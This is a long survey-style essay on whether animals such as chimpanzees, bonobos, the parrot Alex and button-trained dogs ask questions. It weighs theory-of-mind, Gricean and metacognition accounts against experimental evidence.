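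Jordania thinks chimpanzees do not recognise that others know things. He relied on a 1991 remark by David Premack and Verena Dasser, who said that chimpanzees had passed tests suggesting that they attribute motives and perceptions to others, but that there was still no decisive evidence that they attribute states like knowledge. *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Call and Tomasello, 2008) later reported solid evidence from several kinds of experiment that chimpanzees understand what others see and know. It reported no evidence that they understand false beliefs, but an animal can choose whom to ask without understanding false beliefs. If Call and Tomasello are right, chimpanzees have the understanding that Jordania thought they lacked.

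Holbo gives an example of how a chimpanzee might use this understanding without asking. One chimpanzee knows that another knows where some food is hidden, and watches the other's gaze to find it. The second chimpanzee realises this and looks the wrong way. The first is treating the second as a source of information, but has good reason not to draw attention to itself by asking.

Jordania's remarks about children create another difficulty for him. He says they use question intonation before they are one, but develop theory of mind only at around four. If these babies are really asking questions, then asking does not require the theory of mind that develops at four, and apes might not need it either. Jordania finds this fascinating, but does not explain how it fits with his view that using another's mind as a source of information is one of the highest forms of theory of mind.

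Jordania could respond by distinguishing knowledge from belief. Children first pass tests that require acting on an understanding of false beliefs at around four. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) cite a direct comparison by Wellman and Liu, which found that children understand the difference between knowledge and ignorance earlier than that. So well before she is four, a child might grasp that her mother knows something she doesn't, though Jordania would need this to be true of babies under one. But chimpanzees also seem to understand knowledge and ignorance, so the distinction would make it harder for him to explain why apes don't ask.

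One extract from his book in Rational Faiths attributes Sarah's silence to a different cause, an "inability to recognize deficiencies in its own knowledge". An ape with this problem might see that her trainer knew where the food was but never notice that she didn't know herself. This would explain why she never asked, but it would not show that she failed to see her trainer as a source of information.

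### Expecting an answer

An ape that understands what others know might still have no reason to think they will share it. Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions*, argues that apes communicate almost entirely to get others to do what they want. People do this too, but they also inform others to be helpful and share experiences just to share them. Even babies who cannot yet talk will point out an object an adult is looking for, with no apparent reward.

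Tomasello supports the contrast with an experiment by Bullinger and colleagues, which gave chimpanzees and young children the chance to point to a hidden tool. The experimenter would then use the tool to get a reward, either for whoever had pointed or for herself. The chimpanzees pointed reliably only when the reward was for them, while the children pointed reliably in both conditions. Since the chimpanzees were evidently able to point to the tool, the difference seems to be one of motive.

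If chimpanzees seldom tell each other anything unless they benefit, a chimpanzee that asked another where the food was would rarely get an answer. In another experiment that Tomasello describes, chimpanzees and three-year-old children watched someone reach for a tool that they knew did not work. The chimpanzees handed it to him, but the children fetched the tool he needed. Answering a question requires working out what the asker needs to know, which is another reason a chimpanzee might not get much help by asking. As a rare exception to his account, Tomasello allows that wild chimpanzees sometimes warn others of a specific danger.

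This may explain why chimpanzees do not ask each other questions, but it is less convincing for Sarah. She dealt with people every day, and they responded to her messages by giving her fruit or washing an apple. An ape raised among people who readily tell it things has a good chance to learn that people share information. Jordania himself thought it would be strange for an ape to ask a machine a question but never ask its trainers, who could reply.

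Selfish animals might be bad at answering questions and still be keen to ask them, so the results need not mean that apes have no motive to exchange information. Pointing out a tool for someone else's benefit is a favour, whereas asking usually benefits the asker. A chimpanzee that asks where the food is hopes to eat it, much as the chimpanzees in Bullinger's experiment hoped for a reward when they pointed for themselves.

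If apes don't ask, then, it would have to be because the information itself doesn't interest them. That is plausible for some questions. Sarah may not have cared where her trainer was going, since knowing would not have got her any food. It is much less plausible when the answer would lead to food. An ape that wanted its dinner, knew its trainer had put the food somewhere and was used to getting helpful replies would have a good reason to ask where it was. If it still never asked, that would be far better evidence for Jordania's view than Sarah's silence about her trainers' plans.

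### Do apes mean to be understood?

A defender of the view could also set a higher standard for asking. If asking requires the intentions that Grice described, an asker must want the addressee to recognise that she wants an answer. Apes might use signals to get information from each other without asking in this sense.

Scott-Phillips (2015), in *Meaning in great ape communication*, illustrates these intentions with a girl called Mary, who wants her mother to see that she is unwell. Mary could pull a sad face and point to her pale forehead. If she fears that an obvious performance will spoil her chances of a day off school, she could instead pretend to be asleep with her forehead in full view. She wants her mother to notice how pale she is in both cases, but she means something in Grice's sense only when she points.

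Moore, who defends the view that apes communicate in this way, agrees with Scott-Phillips that the difference between Mary's two methods is what matters, but they disagree about what would be good evidence of it in apes. As Scott-Phillips presents it, Moore begins with experiments on children in which an adult makes eye contact to show that a gesture is a message. Researchers generally accept those experiments, and apes often make eye contact before they gesture, so Moore thinks we have enough reason to say the same about apes. Scott-Phillips replies that eye contact has other uses. For example, he sometimes looks a driver in the eye when he crosses a road, but usually only to check whether the driver is looking at him.

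He thinks an experiment could settle the matter by giving the animal a reason to be open in one condition and to hide its intention in another. Grosse and colleagues did this with children aged three and five, who knew something that would help an adult they were playing with. The children told the adult openly when they had no reason to think the adult would mind, but when they knew the adult did not want help, they often hid the fact that they were passing on the information. By 2015 nobody had run a comparable experiment on apes, and adapting this one would be hard because it relied on conversation and on the children's wish to help.

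In the meantime, Scott-Phillips thinks apes probably do not have Gricean intentions. Wild apes do not point things out to each other, and apes that have not grown up among people do badly when a person tries to show them which container has food in it. No one had done such an experiment on babies who cannot yet talk either, but he is readier to believe that they have these intentions, because they will certainly have them later. Anyone who denies that babies have them has to explain how babies go from communicating without such intentions to communicating with them.

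Scott-Phillips and Heintz (2023), in *Animal Communication in Linguistic and Cognitive Perspective*, acknowledge that some ape gestures look human. Male bonobos beckon by stretching out an arm and sweeping it back towards themselves, often to invite another bonobo to mate. Apes also scratch themselves loudly to request grooming. They take account of whether the other ape is paying attention, and if a gesture fails, they repeat it or try another. But Scott-Phillips and Heintz find it hard to explain why animals with the same ability as people would communicate about so few things. They suggest that apes deliberately direct each other's attention, which is related to Gricean communication, but do not aim to reveal an intention to inform.

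Beckoning and scratching are requests for action, so even if Moore is right, an ape could make them with fully Gricean intentions without ever wanting to be told anything. If he is wrong, an ape could still have a signal that got others to show it where food was. Whether that signal would be a question depends on whether asking requires Gricean intentions, a requirement that might also rule out babies' first questions.

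## The view that some trained animals have asked

One genuine question from any animal would refute the claim that only humans ask. The best candidates come from chimpanzees that used signs or a keyboard and from a grey parrot that spoke English. More recently, pet owners have posted videos of dogs that seem to ask questions by pressing buttons that play recorded words.

Anyone can add a question mark when transcribing an animal's words, so it helps to apply the same checks to every case. Suppose Ann and Bob's cat meows, Ann points to a box, and the cat goes to it. Before calling the meow a question, we should check that the cat didn't know where the food was, that it was meowing at Ann, that her pointing satisfied it, and that it used what she told it. A teacher's exam question fails the first check, and wondering aloud fails the second. A request for action normally fails the third, because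 pointing wouldn't satisfy a cat that wanted its bowl filled. An animal that likes getting a response but doesn't care what the response is fails the fourth.

An animal could pass all four checks without thinking about what Ann knows. The checks only identify requests for information, but Jordania says that no animal makes even those.

### Chimpanzees raised with sign language

The Gardners began teaching Washoe American Sign Language in Reno, Nevada, in 1966. They later raised other infant chimpanzees, including Moja, Tatu and Dar, as if they were deaf human children. According to *Contingency in requests of signing*, the chimpanzees wore clothes, sat in highchairs and helped with chores, and their human families used only sign language during everyday activities. The families asked the chimpanzees questions to encourage them to sign. They also tried to answer questions, so the chimpanzees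 had a much better opportunity to ask something than Sarah did when she replaced question marks on a board.

The Gardners hoped, among other things, to get Washoe to ask questions. Jordania, in the pages Holbo quotes, says she never did, but the Gardners disagreed. In a 1989 review, they listed "what" and "who" among the signs that Washoe, Moja, Tatu and Dar used reliably. They had counted a sign for Washoe only after three observers had seen her use it spontaneously and appropriately, and she had then used it every day for 15 days. That is a fairly strict rule for vocabulary, but a sign could meet it without anyone checking whether she wanted an answer.

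In the lecture where she reported that the chimpanzees signed "that what?", Beatrix Gardner also said that they would point to the object and look at their handler, then look away once the handler had made the sign for it. Sometimes a chimpanzee went through many objects this way in a single session.

By this description, the chimpanzees pass the first three checks. They presumably did not know the signs for objects that were new to them, they looked at a particular person, and they were satisfied with a sign even though nobody had handed them anything. The fourth check is harder because, although the chimpanzees learned the signs for many objects, people were naming things for them all day. A chimpanzee that later signed "hat" may not have learned the sign by asking.

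The description is also one listener's memory of a speaker's summary. A chimpanzee that went through a roomful of objects may have been enjoying a game of exchanging signs with its handler. The handler could have tested this by sometimes replying with a meaningless gesture. If the chimpanzee had looked away as contentedly as it did after a real sign, it probably only wanted a response.

Signers of American Sign Language can also turn an ordinary sentence into a question by raising their eyebrows, tilting their head and keeping eye contact, which researchers call the questioning look. They also hold a sign for longer than usual. If chimpanzees did these things, they could ask questions without question words, and a search of written transcripts for "what" and "who" would miss those questions.

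Chimpanzees can alter signs to change what they convey. *Cross-fostered chimpanzees modulate signs of American Sign Language* analyses videos of Tatu just before she turned four, and reports that she changed the direction of her action signs to show who should act, as human signers do. *Chimpanzees coordinate interrogative markers to ask questions* (2023) uses archived video to compare how long chimpanzees held their signs with and without a questioning look, and concludes that they combine holding a sign with the look to ask questions.

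This is good evidence for the second check, since an animal that looks steadily at someone while holding a sign is surely addressing that person. It is weaker evidence for the others, because human signers also look at their partner and hold a sign when they have finished their turn and want the other person to take over. A chimpanzee that has asked for a drink has good reason to do the same. Raised eyebrows in American Sign Language usually mark yes-or-no questions, which are easy to confuse with requests. "Drink?" may be used to find out whether there is any drink, but people more often use it to get some.

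*Interactive use of sign language by cross-fostered chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2000) looked more closely at how these chimpanzees answer. A person waited for a chimpanzee to start a conversation, then responded with a general request for more information, a question on the same topic, a question off the topic, or a negative statement. The chimpanzees adjusted their replies to what she had signed. This shows that they could take part in a conversation, but it was the person who asked the questions.

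### What Terrace saw on the tapes

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show that a chimpanzee could make sentences. In his project, teachers taught a chimpanzee named Nim about 125 signs and wrote down more than 19,000 combinations he made. Terrace changed his mind when he studied the videotapes. In 1979, he and his colleagues reported that only 12% of Nim's utterances on the tapes were spontaneous, meaning that they did not follow something his teacher had signed. Nearly 40% repeated some or all of what the teacher had just signed. Young children starting to combine words imitate less than 20% of the time, and less as they get older. Nim also often signed while his teacher was still signing, whereas children learning to talk interrupt much less.

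Terrace then watched films of Washoe and concluded that her teachers had been prompting her too. For example, her teacher had been pointing to the objects when she signed "baby in my drink" about a doll in her cup.

The Gardners and their supporters replied that Nim's teachers had drilled him in a small, bare classroom, where a child might not have said much either. Later recordings supported their objection. Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager found that Nim signed spontaneously far more often when a person chatted with him than when a person drilled him. So the 12% figure does not describe everything Nim could do, and it would be rash to apply it to the chimpanzees in Reno.

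Even so, "that what?" is a phrase we should expect prompting to produce, because handlers were always asking the chimpanzees what things were. If a handler had just asked about a hat, the chimpanzee could have signed the question back, copied her steady look, and waited for her to carry on. Imitation is a much worse explanation if the chimpanzee pointed to something that nobody had mentioned. We would need to see what the handler was doing in the seconds before the chimpanzee signed to tell which usually happened. Beatrix Gardner may well have been right that her chimpanzees asked for names, but anyone who takes Terrace's tapes seriously will need more evidence than her description.

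### The word for a box

A keyboard avoids part of this problem, because a computer can record who pressed which keys and in what order. Duane Rumbaugh's team in Atlanta gave Lana a keyboard whose keys each had a geometric symbol, called a lexigram, that stood for a word. If she pressed the keys for "please machine give piece of apple" in the right order, a machine gave her a piece of apple. When she wanted something from a person, she started with the question-mark key. She got Timothy Gill, who worked with her, to hand her a can by pressing "? Tim give Lana this can".

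Given this habit, Lana's message about the broken food machine, "?You move food into room?", was much more likely a request for action than a question. "You" was probably a person, not the machine as Jordania assumed, because Lana normally called the machine "machine". She began requests to people with a question mark. She wanted somebody to bring the food in, and it is hard to imagine that "no" would have satisfied her.

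Rumbaugh and Gill also described a more interesting exchange. Gill had put some sweets in a box. Lana knew the words for a can and a bowl, but nobody had taught her the word for a box. She asked for the can and then the bowl, and Gill gave her an empty one each time. After several attempts, she pressed "? Tim give Lana name of this". Gill told her it was a box. She then pressed "? Tim give Lana this box", and he gave it to her.

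This passes all four checks. Lana did not know the word, and she addressed Gill by name. His answer satisfied her, at least in that she stopped asking for the name, and she used it at once to get the sweets. Her request took the form "give me the name", but it was still a question because Gill could only meet it with information. She asked because she wanted the sweets, but people also ask for directions because they want to get somewhere.

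The main doubt is whether Lana meant to ask for a name or happened to produce a string that worked. In 1980, the psychologists Claudia Thompson and Russell Church analysed thousands of her messages and argued that she needed only a handful of stock sentences with gaps, which she could have learned to fill by associating each symbol with an object, a person or a situation. One of these sentences began "? Tim give Lana", and she knew the phrase "name of this" from lessons in which people had asked her the names of things. After trying "can" and "bowl" in the gap without success, she may have tried "name of this" without knowing what would happen.

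Lana immediately put the symbol from Gill's reply into the right gap. She may have pressed the keys at random before that, but then she would have had no particular reason to treat the symbol as the missing word. It would be odd to dismiss this as luck if she had done the same with many unnamed objects, and had not done so when she already knew the name, but we can't learn that from a single conversation. The conversation is still the best evidence that an ape has asked a question. Lana needed a piece of information to get some food, a kind of situation that Sarah's trainers never arranged.

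### Two chimpanzees and two pigeons

Sherman and Austin were two younger chimpanzees who learned to use lexigrams with each other. In an experiment that Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and Sally Boysen published in 1978, one chimpanzee watched a person put one of 11 foods in a container, then went back to the keyboard and named the food while the other watched. The second chimpanzee then used the keyboard to request that food, and if he chose correctly, they both got some. They nearly always succeeded. When the first chimpanzee could not use the keyboard, the second did no better than chance.

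So the second chimpanzee did not know what the food was and used what his partner told him. But he did not have to ask, because naming the food was part of the routine. He would have been asking if he had prompted his partner, say by nudging him towards the keyboard when he was slow to name the food. The success rates depend on what his partner named and what he then requested, so they cannot show whether he ever prompted his partner.

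In another experiment, one of the two chimpanzees could see food that he could reach only with a certain tool, and the other had the tools. The first chimpanzee asked for the right tool on the keyboard, and his partner handed it over. *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* (Melis and Rossano, 2022) lists this among cases where one ape knows something that the other needs to know. The request for action was impressive, but it came from the chimpanzee who knew which tool was needed. A question would have come from his partner, perhaps by holding up a tool and waiting for a yes or no.

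Melis and Rossano note that both chimpanzees had already practised their roles with people. They think apes generally signal quite flexibly in tasks like this but struggle to use the information others give them. If so, an ape without such practice might gain little from asking, even if it understood that its partner knew something.

In 1980, Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner produced a similar exchange between two pigeons, Jack and Jill. Jack pecked a key labelled "What color?" Jill looked behind a curtain at a coloured light that Jack could not see, and pecked the letter that stood for its colour. Jack then pecked a key labelled "Thank you", which gave Jill food, and pecked the matching colour to get his own. The experimenters had taught the birds each step by rewarding them.

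Jack appears to pass the four checks as well as Lana does. He did not know the colour, his peck prompted Jill to respond, he moved on when she had replied, and he used her reply. Yet few people would say that he asked her anything, because his ignorance seems to have played no part in his pecking. Pecking "What color?" was the first step in a sequence that led to food, and he might well have pecked it even if he could have seen the light.

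This suggests making the first check stricter. An animal should ask because it does not know the answer, so it should ask less, or not at all, when it does know. Lana meets this stricter check better than Jack, because she asked for cans and bowls by name and requested a name only when she did not have one. The chimpanzees in Reno would meet it if they used "that what?" only for unfamiliar objects, as Beatrix Gardner's description suggests.

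### Kanzi and Panbanisha

The bonobo Kanzi started using lexigrams after watching people try to teach them to his adoptive mother. Panbanisha grew up with a keyboard from infancy. Both understood a good deal of spoken English, so they are natural candidates for having asked questions, and Daniel Lindquist suggested to Holbo that Kanzi was the ape most likely to have asked one. He pointed out that Kanzi requests particular tools and foods, but those are requests for action.

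Patricia Greenfield and Savage-Rumbaugh classified Kanzi's utterances over five months and counted about 96% as requests and the other 4% as comments. A few of the requests could have been questions. If Kanzi pressed the symbol for Austin, for example, he might have wanted to visit Austin or to know where he was, and taking him to see Austin would have satisfied either wish. No exchange in which Kanzi or Panbanisha clearly wanted information is as well known as Lana's, so they add little to the case that apes ask questions.

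### A parrot that watched people ask

Irene Pepperberg started training the grey parrot Alex in 1977, when he was 13 months old. Earlier researchers had little success teaching birds to talk by giving them food for saying the right words. In Orval Mowrer's studies, a parrot might learn to say "hello" for food when its trainer appeared. It would then say "hello" at other times, get nothing and eventually give up. Pepperberg thought this training confused the meaning of a word with the food that followed it.

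She instead used model/rival training, which she adapted from the German biologist Dietmar Todt. As Pepperberg explains in *Talking with Alex* (1998), the parrot watches one person hold up an object and ask another person a question about it, such as "What color?" If the second person answers correctly, she gets praise and the object to play with. If she answers wrongly, the trainer scolds her, hides the object for a while and tells her to try again. She is both the parrot's model and its rival for the trainer's attention. The two people then swap roles and repeat the exchange, and both also question the parrot.

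Pepperberg added role swapping to Todt's method. In Todt's version, one person always asked questions such as "What is your name?" and the other always gave answers such as "My name is Lora". His parrots picked up new phrases quickly, usually within a week, but would talk only to their own trainer. Pepperberg (1999) writes in *How cognitive processing and social interaction affect allospecific vocal learning* that birds trained without the swap also fail to learn both parts of the exchange. Her own birds would talk to anyone. Pepperberg (2021) adds in *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication* that they also learned to ask questions.

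This could help explain why Sarah never asked anything. Much like Todt's parrots, she had spent her lessons answering questions and had no reason to think she could ask them too. The comparison deserves only limited weight because the species and laboratories were different. But a researcher who wanted an ape to ask questions would do well to let it watch two people take turns asking them.

A parrot could learn the asker's lines in this way without wanting to know anything. The trainers could see the colour of the object, so they already knew the answer whenever the parrot heard them ask "What color?" It also saw that whoever asked got to hold the toy and had everyone's attention, so a parrot that said "What color?" might be copying a role it had seen people enjoy. Pepperberg says Alex could also use the phrase "You tell me". His trainers said this to him when they wanted him to answer, so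 he may have copied even this apparent request for information. According to the encyclopedia article *Alex (parrot)*, he later took the trainers' part in another way, by helping to teach a younger parrot and correcting its mistakes, a role in which an animal checks what someone else knows.

Alex could learn to say things he did not understand. Pepperberg thinks his goodbyes at the end of the day were probably simple mimicry. In one experiment, she and her colleagues taught him a string of eight number words, based on Korean, without connecting them to any quantities. Two people demonstrated the string, swapping roles as usual, and Alex got whatever treat he asked for when he said it correctly. He took nine months to learn it, though a new word normally took him a few weeks at most. After that, he recited it whenever someone said "Say number?", but he could not learn to use it for counting.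 He never managed to stop after the third word when he was shown three objects.

But Alex did not learn most of his words this way, and other experiments suggest that grey parrots are more selective about the speech they learn than their reputation implies. Two young birds, Alo and Kyaaro, learned none of the words in audiotapes of training sessions or videos of Alex's lessons. They did well when people taught them in the ordinary way, and Kyaaro correctly named nails, wood, wool and cork 35 times out of 40 each. Pepperberg concludes that the birds learn to use a word when they can see what it refers to, what it is good for and how people use it with each other. If so, a bird that has learned "What color?" from live training has probably learned something about what the phrase does, perhaps that it gets people to name colours, or only that it gets them to talk.

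### Alex and the mirror

The most famous question by an animal supposedly came from a parrot named Alex, in a washroom in 1980. Funnell (2025), in *You Be Good. I Love You*, tells the story as the student Kathy Davidson reported it. Alex looked at his reflection and said "What's that?" Davidson told him it was him, and that he was a parrot. He looked again and said "What color?" She told him he was grey, and that is how he learned the word.

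The encyclopedia article, citing a 2002 book by Steven Wise, says instead that Alex learned the word after hearing it six times. Neither version is a recording, and the difference affects the third check. If Alex moved on after one answer, it probably satisfied him, but if he heard the answer six times, either he kept asking or Davidson kept telling him.

The article also calls this the first question that any animal had asked, and "an existential one". Lana asked Gill for the name of the box several years earlier, so if requests for words count, Alex was not the first. His question was existential only if he knew that the parrot in the mirror was himself, and nothing he said suggests that he did. He could have said the same things about a stranger or a new toy. When Pepperberg and her colleagues later gave Alo and Kyaaro mirrors, the birds could use them to find hidden objects but showed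 no clear sign of recognising themselves.

"What color?" would still be a question even if Alex had thought he was looking at another bird. He had no word for grey, he was talking to someone who was there to hear him, and he later used the word. By 1998, grey was one of seven colours he could name when shown objects. Pepperberg had also taught her parrots to say "I want" followed by the name of what they wanted, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a bird that said "cork" was naming the cork or asking for it. If somebody gave Alex the wrong thing, he said "Nuh" and asked again. So "What color?" was probably not a request for an object, since he could use "I want" for that.

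Alex may instead have wanted attention when he said "What color?" Pepperberg found that Alo and Kyaaro often said "hello" to get the attention of a person watching videos with them, and "What color?" would have worked at least as well. Terrace, who was unimpressed by both Nim and Alex, told the New York Times in 1999 that something outside Alex guided his every response. On this view, Alex said "What color?" when he saw a coloured object because he had so often heard people say it while he was looking at one.

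Alex seems to have known more about the phrase than he did about the Korean numbers, which makes Terrace's explanation less convincing. He answered "What color?" and "What shape?" correctly about 80% of the time, even when people asked him both questions about the same object, so he evidently knew what sort of answer each called for. This doesn't show that he wanted an answer when he asked, just as Sarah's understanding of questions didn't show that she did, but it makes it less likely that the words were meaningless to him.

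Pepperberg says that outside formal sessions Alex could also ask his trainers about new things in the laboratory, with phrases like "What's here?", "What toy?" and "What shape?" This is potentially better evidence than the mirror, because he had several questions to choose from. If he had asked "What color?" about a key in a colour he had never seen, and "What shape?" about a green object of an unfamiliar shape, his questions would have matched the gaps in his knowledge, as the stricter first check requires. A count of what he asked about familiar and unfamiliar objects would have been stronger evidence than the mirror story.

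Pepperberg claims less about such questions than many people who retell the story. In *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* (2021), she writes that Alex used labels he knew to request new ones. She thinks that asking "What's this?" about an unfamiliar object shows an understanding of how symbols relate to one another. An animal must have some idea that things have names before it can ask for one. Her claim is about Alex's understanding of words, and it could be true even if he had no idea that his trainers knew more words than he did.

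Pepperberg also mentions that the first time a trainer asked Alex "What color bigger?" about two objects of equal size, he said "What's same?" He may have been asking which question he was supposed to answer. But he had often heard "What's same?" while looking at pairs of objects that had something in common, and two objects of the same size could easily have reminded him of it. Pepperberg cites this as evidence that he recognised the similarity, which is consistent with either explanation.

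After Alex the parrot learned "gray", he began to produce similar sounds, such as "grape", "grain" and "chain". Pepperberg thinks he probably wasn't trying to say these words, but his trainers gave the sounds meaning by teaching him about the things they named. A parrot might come to ask real questions in a similar way, without starting out curious. If Alex first said "What color?" in play or in imitation, and people always responded by naming a colour, he could have discovered that it was a good way to get the names of colours. If he then used it for that purpose, it would be reasonable to call it a question. He would have learned the words through training, but children also learn their words from other people.

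### Dogs with buttons

Thousands of pet owners have given their dogs buttons that each play a recorded word. Owners usually teach a word by pressing its button and then acting on the word, for example by pressing "outside" and opening the door. Some dogs also have buttons for "who", "what", "where" and "why". A sheepadoodle called Bunny became famous online for pressing combinations that looked like questions about herself, such as "dog why dog".

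In 2024, Amalia Bastos, Federico Rossano and colleagues published the largest study so far of how dogs use these buttons. It covered 152 dogs over 21 months and included about 195,000 presses by the dogs, which owners had logged in an app. Some two-button combinations, such as "outside" and "potty", came up more often than chance would predict, so random pressing did not explain the results. The dogs did not simply copy their owners either. Owners favored "I love you" much more than the dogs did, while the dogs preferred words for things like food, play and going out.

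The study therefore partly answers the kind of criticism Terrace made of the ape projects, and with far more animals. But most of the combinations that stood out were ones a dog could use to get something. The researchers did not test whether a dog pressing a button lacked any information, or what it did with a reply. They also looked for patterns across the whole group, so their results cannot show that a particular dog meant anything by a particular string. Bunny's "dog why dog" may have been an accident even if most dogs press "outside" on purpose.

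A further problem with videos posted online is that owners choose which ones to post. A dog that presses hundreds of buttons a week will occasionally press "who" and "this" near a mirror, and its owner is more likely to share that than "food food outside". Owners also tend to respond to an apparent question with delight and a long explanation. A dog that enjoys this response could learn to press "why" deliberately without wanting to know the reason for anything.

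A better test would be a question whose answer a dog could use. If a dog presses "where" and "dad", its owner can say "upstairs" or "at work". If the dog went upstairs after the first answer, settled down after the second, and didn't press the buttons when dad was in front of it, that would be at least as good evidence of asking as anything Lana or Alex did, and an owner could easily repeat the test. If the dog kept pressing until dad came home, it was probably asking for dad rather than asking where he was.

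## The view that questioning needs no model of another mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that neither people nor dogs need to think about their own minds to ask a question, let alone about anyone else's. A dog that presses "where" and "dad" to find out where dad is seems to know that it lacks some information and to want it, which would mean that it is thinking about its own mind. But according to Carruthers, the dog only has to be in a state whose content is *where dad is*, which is about dad and not about anyone's knowledge.

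Carruthers calls such states questioning attitudes. A belief has a proposition as its content, such as *the food is in the left-hand box*, whereas a questioning attitude has a question, such as *which box the food is in*. A cat in this state represents two possible answers and is inclined to act in ways that will settle which is correct. If Carruthers is right, an animal can have a question without metacognition or theory of mind, though asking it would be a further step.

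### How curiosity drives a search

Carruthers and Williams compare curiosity with fear. Someone who is afraid of a bear feels an urge to run and must make an effort to stand still, though she can also plan an escape. Curiosity likewise produces an urge to approach or look closer, and it can lead to planning. It normally lasts until the animal acquires a belief that answers the question, such as the belief that the food is in the box when the question is where the food is.

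Ignorance sets off this questioning, but the animal need not recognise that it is ignorant, just as a car without a fuel gauge still stops when it runs out of petrol. For example, a hungry bird that stores food may search its memory for a hiding place. If nothing comes to mind, the bird starts to wonder where there is food and goes looking. Its failure to remember causes the search, but it need not have the thought *I don't remember*.

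*Curious to Know* (Haziza, 2022) traces this view to Dennis Whitcomb and Jane Friedman. Whitcomb treats curiosity as a desire that only knowledge can satisfy, but says that its content is just a question. Friedman and Carruthers say that curiosity is its own kind of attitude, not a desire. Haziza finds Whitcomb's version implausible because wanting to know what Bob is doing is different from wanting to see what he is doing. If the content of both desires were *what Bob is doing*, nothing would distinguish them. Friedman and Carruthers avoid this problem because they don't have to explain how a desire could have a question as its content.

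### The argument from metacognition

The main argument for questioning attitudes has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many animals are curious.
2. A desire to know something is a desire about one's own mind, because knowing is a state of mind.
3. Many of these curious animals have no thoughts or desires about their own minds.
4. So curiosity is not a desire to know.

If the argument works, it shows that the content of curiosity leaves out knowledge. A question is then an obvious candidate for that content, but the argument does not show that the content is a question.

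To support the first premise, Carruthers and Williams cite experiments in which animals gave up food for information. Gipson and colleagues found that pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that gave it three-quarters of the time, when only the first option included an immediate signal of whether food was coming. The signal did not affect whether the food came. Carruthers and Williams compare the pigeons' choice to paying for express mail to find out sooner whether one has won a lottery.

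But the pigeons may just have liked the signal that promised food. Fortes and colleagues concluded in 2016 that pigeons disregard bad news, whereas a bird that wanted to know whether food was coming should value bad news as much as good. Stahl and Feigenson's work with human babies is more convincing. Babies who saw a toy apparently pass through a wall later banged it on a surface, while those who saw it hover in the air repeatedly dropped it. They seemed to be trying to find out something specific, at an age when babies aren't generally thought to reflect on their own ignorance.

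Carruthers and Williams support the third premise partly with an argument about evolution. People are not very good at judging what they know, and they get better at it late in childhood, partly through teaching. If monkeys could already do it, natural selection would have had a long time to improve the skill in humans, who depend heavily on learning. This argument is suggestive at best, since a useful skill can still be hard to improve.

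### Can a cat want to know?

Haziza thinks the argument treats curiosity and the desire to know unequally. We call a cat curious, but we also say it wants to see what is under the bed, and wanting to see is a desire about one's own perception. If ordinary talk is a good guide to animal minds, the cat has both the curiosity and the desire. Carruthers appeals instead to behaviour, such as walking round a strange object and sniffing it. But if a person did that, we would say she wanted to know what it was.

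Haziza himself takes curiosity to be a desire to come to know something for its own sake, which other desires can outweigh. Someone who needs medicine may want to know whether the pharmacy is open without being curious about it. Someone who has heard that learning what is in a box will kill her can be very curious and still leave it shut. He also points out that it sounds contradictory to say you are curious why dogs bark but have no desire to know why.

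Carruthers and Williams suggest that we describe curiosity as something like "wanting to know" because we start life without a concept of it. On their account, we start with a few basic concepts of mental states, such as wanting, thinking and seeing, and have to combine these to describe curiosity. If so, the way we talk about curiosity is evidence about our concepts but not much evidence about curiosity itself.

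Haziza also denies that wanting to know requires a concept of knowledge. Both sides agree that a curious animal somehow detects that it lacks knowledge, acts to get it, and stops when it has it. He thinks an agent can have desires about something if it can reliably detect whether it is so and bring it about when it is not. A cat could then want to know what is under the bed without having a concept of knowledge.

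This standard seems too easy to meet. A thirsty dog reliably corrects the salt level in its blood by drinking, but it would be odd to say that the dog desires less salty blood. Haziza could reply that the dog's body, rather than the dog, detects the salt. He would then have to show that the cat itself, and not just some process in its brain, detects its ignorance.

But Haziza's defence gives little support to the claim that only humans ask questions. If a cat can want to know where its food is without a concept of knowledge, it can have a reason to ask, whether or not we call that reason a questioning attitude.

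### Looking into tubes

Several experiments have tested whether animals look for information when they lack it. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter published an influential one in 2001, with three chimpanzees and three orangutans. An experimenter hid a piece of orange in one of two tubes, and the ape chose a tube by touching it. Each ape watched him hide the fruit in a quarter of its 128 trials, and a screen blocked its view in the rest. The ape could bend down and look into the tubes before choosing.

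The apes looked more often when they had not seen where the fruit went. In those trials, they chose correctly 83% of the time when they looked and 45% of the time, about chance, when they did not. In a second experiment, with 11 chimpanzees and three tubes, the chimpanzees again looked more often after the screen had blocked their view. Three never looked. Some of the others began looking only after several trials, but they began suddenly, whereas learning by trial and error is usually gradual. Ten of 12 children aged about two and a half looked.

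On the metacognitive reading, an ape looks because it knows it does not know where the food is. Carruthers and Williams think the ape looks because it is in a questioning state with the content *where the food is*. An even simpler explanation is that the ape has no question and just searches until it sees food.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe evidence against this last idea. When Call later shook the tube with the food in it, apes that could use the sound to locate food looked less often, although they still had not seen any. Apes might instead look when no tube attracts them strongly enough to reach for it. If so, better food should make them reach sooner and look less, but it had neither effect on apes or macaques.

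These results count against two of the simplest explanations, but they do not help us choose between metacognition and questioning attitudes. A rattle can answer an ape's question about where the food is, and it can also make the ape aware that it knows. On either view, better food gives the ape more reason to settle the question.

Neither view easily explains one result from the second experiment. When chimpanzees saw the food on their first look, they still looked into other tubes about half the time. An ape driven by the question of where the food was should have stopped once it saw the food, and so should an ape that knew that it knew. The chimpanzees may have been double-checking, or may simply have liked looking through tubes.

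In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) discriminate between knowing and not knowing*, Hampton, Zivin and Murray (2004) let rhesus monkeys choose among four tubes, one of which held food. Most of the monkeys chose without looking when they had seen the food go in, but often looked first when they had not. Hampton and colleagues concluded that monkeys can tell knowing from not knowing. The monkeys can in the sense that they behave differently in the two cases, but a monkey could do that by reaching when it remembers where the food is and searching when it doesn't, without ever thinking about its memory.

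Over many trials, a monkey might also learn that looking helps after somebody puts up a screen. Rosati and Santos avoided this problem in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* (2016) by giving each of 120 monkeys a single choice. A person appeared to hide food in one of two tubes that met in the middle. Monkeys that had seen where the food went tended to search there, while those whose view had been blocked tended to go to the junction and peer in, since they could check both tubes from there.

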